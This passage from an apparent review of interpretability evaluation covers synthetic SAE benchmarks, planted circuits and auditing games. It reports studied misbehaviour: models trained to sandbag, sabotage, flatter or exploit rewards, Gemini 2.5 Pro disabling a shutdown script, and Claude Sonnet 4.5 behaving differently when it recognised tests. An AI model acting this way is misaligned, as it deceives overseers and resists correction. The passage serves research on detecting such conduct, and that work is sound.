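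Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent and argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. That isn't certain, because their artificial space is unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. Their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B used 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger artificial dataset in which features can be correlated and form hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on it, and TopK did best again. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others. Explained variance was somewhat useful for comparing the designs, since it ranked them in nearly the same order. But BatchTopK had an average similarity of only 0.49 despite an explained variance of 0.89. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso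 also found that another design, the matching pursuit SAE, improves its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models. On Gemma, TopK SAEs with frozen parts scored close to fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the design's success was an artefact of the artificial data. But this conclusion relies on metrics that their paper criticises. Gemma's true features are unknown, so nobody can check whether TopK finds more of them.

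Researchers can also use planted features to test the metrics themselves. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, then added three with random or shuffled weights and a perfect one built from the true features. A good metric should rank the perfect SAE first and the three damaged ones last.

### Planted circuits

Researchers can build a known circuit into a model by starting with the algorithm. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts how often each word occurs, the researchers know which attention heads do the counting.

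Suppose a compiled network has 1,000 connections and the program uses 20 of them. A circuit-finding method returns 30 connections, 15 of them correct, so its recall is 75% and its precision is 50%. In an ordinary network, researchers could measure only how well those 30 connections reproduce the network's output. A circuit containing just one of two duplicate pathways would pass that test, but its recall would be below 100%. An AI agent also can't have seen a newly planted circuit in its training data, unlike the published circuits that Claude remembered.

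Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy, with most weights at zero and each variable in its own dimensions. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and others released in 2024, contains small transformers trained to follow a given algorithm. During training, the developers swap activations between inputs and reward the network if its output changes as it would under the algorithm. They also train it so that components outside the planted circuit don't affect the output. One network has a planted circuit for the Mary and John task. The weights look more natural than compiled ones, but developers don't train ordinary language models this way.

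The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) mostly uses ordinary language models with no planted answers, so it mainly scores whether interventions have the predicted effect. It can compare circuits with a known answer only for a model taken from InterpBench. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's importance from gradients or learned which connections to keep. For locating a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, trained linear directions did best, and SAE latents did no better than single neurons. Trained directions are optimised for the effect being scored, which gives them an advantage over SAE latents.

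### Auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained for such a game, which puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips and has dozens of other odd habits. To win, the auditor has to find the single motive behind these habits.

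Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind with human teams in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Anthropic notes that the interpretability tools that succeeded in its earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the behaviour to the training data. Those successes are therefore weaker evidence that someone could discover a motive from activations alone.

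AI agents have since played the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents that could read descriptions of activations beat agents without the descriptions on an automated auditing benchmark, and could succeed even without the training data.

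Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue, and did not examine activations.

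Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Some tools also displayed the right clue, but the agent didn't understand it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, SAE latents pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code.

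### False alarms

If every model in an auditing game is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on some tests), an auditor who suspects every model will do well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) therefore included three innocent models alongside two sandbaggers. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. Their deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, so the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust them. In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

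Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with three saboteurs and two innocent models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five correctly within two hours, using only the models' behaviour. These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the two games don't show that behavioural tools are better than probes. The automated auditor's overall results exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when summarising thousands of conversations.

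### Are planted answers like natural ones?

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its activations. In their games, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest. A tool's score therefore depends heavily on how the experimenters planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which method best resembles the way behaviour arises by accident. Planted behaviour can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decides to sandbag might reason about it in writing, but a model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to.

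*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, when explaining a function with parameters named "max" and "min", Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. It made the error in only 1 of 30 after an AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Another model then predicted, for many such cases, whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with SAEs, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than with the conversation alone.

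All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games. For example, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 21% accuracy at extracting a secret word, compared with 4% for the best rival interpretability method. Besides its natural origin, the new task differed from those games in asking what had caused a behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but stated a causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded patching and steering, since a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment itself. Their result shows that success in auditing games may not carry over to a related task, but it doesn't show whether planting is the reason.

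Researchers can also overfit to a benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against confessing, which may partly explain why interpretability tools stopped helping on models with the stronger training. One of those 12 also supplied their main SAE success, in which the agent discovered a model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the SAE. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their test scores improved early in training, but that longer training could lower some of the auditing scores, a decline that a developer who watched only one score could miss.

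### Usefulness as a test

Researchers can also test whether a method does a real job better than the simplest alternative. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this standard after working on SAEs for much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with few latents, but learned little from this about what SAEs were good for and more from trying them on practical tasks. The team had predicted that probes built on a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false, as Kantamneni and colleagues also found. The team published negative results in March 2025 and reduced its work on SAEs, though it still recommends them for discovering things nobody has thought to look for.

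In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team now bases its research on tasks with measurable results that connect to a safety goal, and tries the easiest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

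In other cases, activations help. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, partly because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simpler steering method.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that much of the scepticism about the field is unfair. Potts thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. The essay also lists improvements that came from interpretability. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to design a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to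 better designs for another type of language model.

These examples show that interpretability has sometimes led to improvements, though Potts defines the field broadly enough to include informal analysis of how networks behave. Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety, and had no safety success story to offer in August 2025. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it without finding a circuit, as far as is publicly known. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came later that year, is closer to a safety success story.

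Some researchers object to judging interpretability by its usefulness. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, the work that survives will be whatever scores best on the metric, which may not be the work that produces understanding. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It thinks some researchers should pursue basic science without a task in mind, and warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now".

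A tool can also be useful when its explanation is false. In the AI regulation case, SAE labels prompted the agent to ask the model about AI policy, and the answers revealed the behaviour. The agent would have won even if the labels had been wrong about what the latents do, as long as they mentioned regulation. An auditor who confirms every lead by other means can tolerate false explanations, but they are a serious problem when no independent check is possible, for example if a developer uses activations to decide whether a model is hiding a motive that it never reveals in tests.

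Lan and colleagues argue that a researcher who says steering "works" still has to define success and show that the benchmark resembles actual use.

### Guidelines and replication

Lan and colleagues want the field to review its findings continuously instead of relying on peer review alone. They propose a shared platform where people could attach failed replications, small corrections and negative results to a published claim at any time. Such results often end up in forum threads or chat servers, where newcomers can't find them, and researchers get little credit for producing them. The platform's software would record which claims depend on which assumptions and warn readers when an assumption fails. A group called Second Look Research already aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies.

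Over time, the community using the proposed interpretability platform would turn recurring lessons into short, revisable guidelines. Biology offers a precedent: a standard that lists the minimum information needed to interpret and repeat experiments measuring gene activity. The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on active users it doesn't yet have.

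Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be tried in practice before anyone trusts them, and to be only one consideration among many, because a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. For example, a team can tick "tested on held-out data" even if its training and test sentences share the same names. Reviewers could test a checklist by applying it to studies of networks built with known circuits, some with correct explanations and some with wrong ones, and counting how many of the wrong ones pass.
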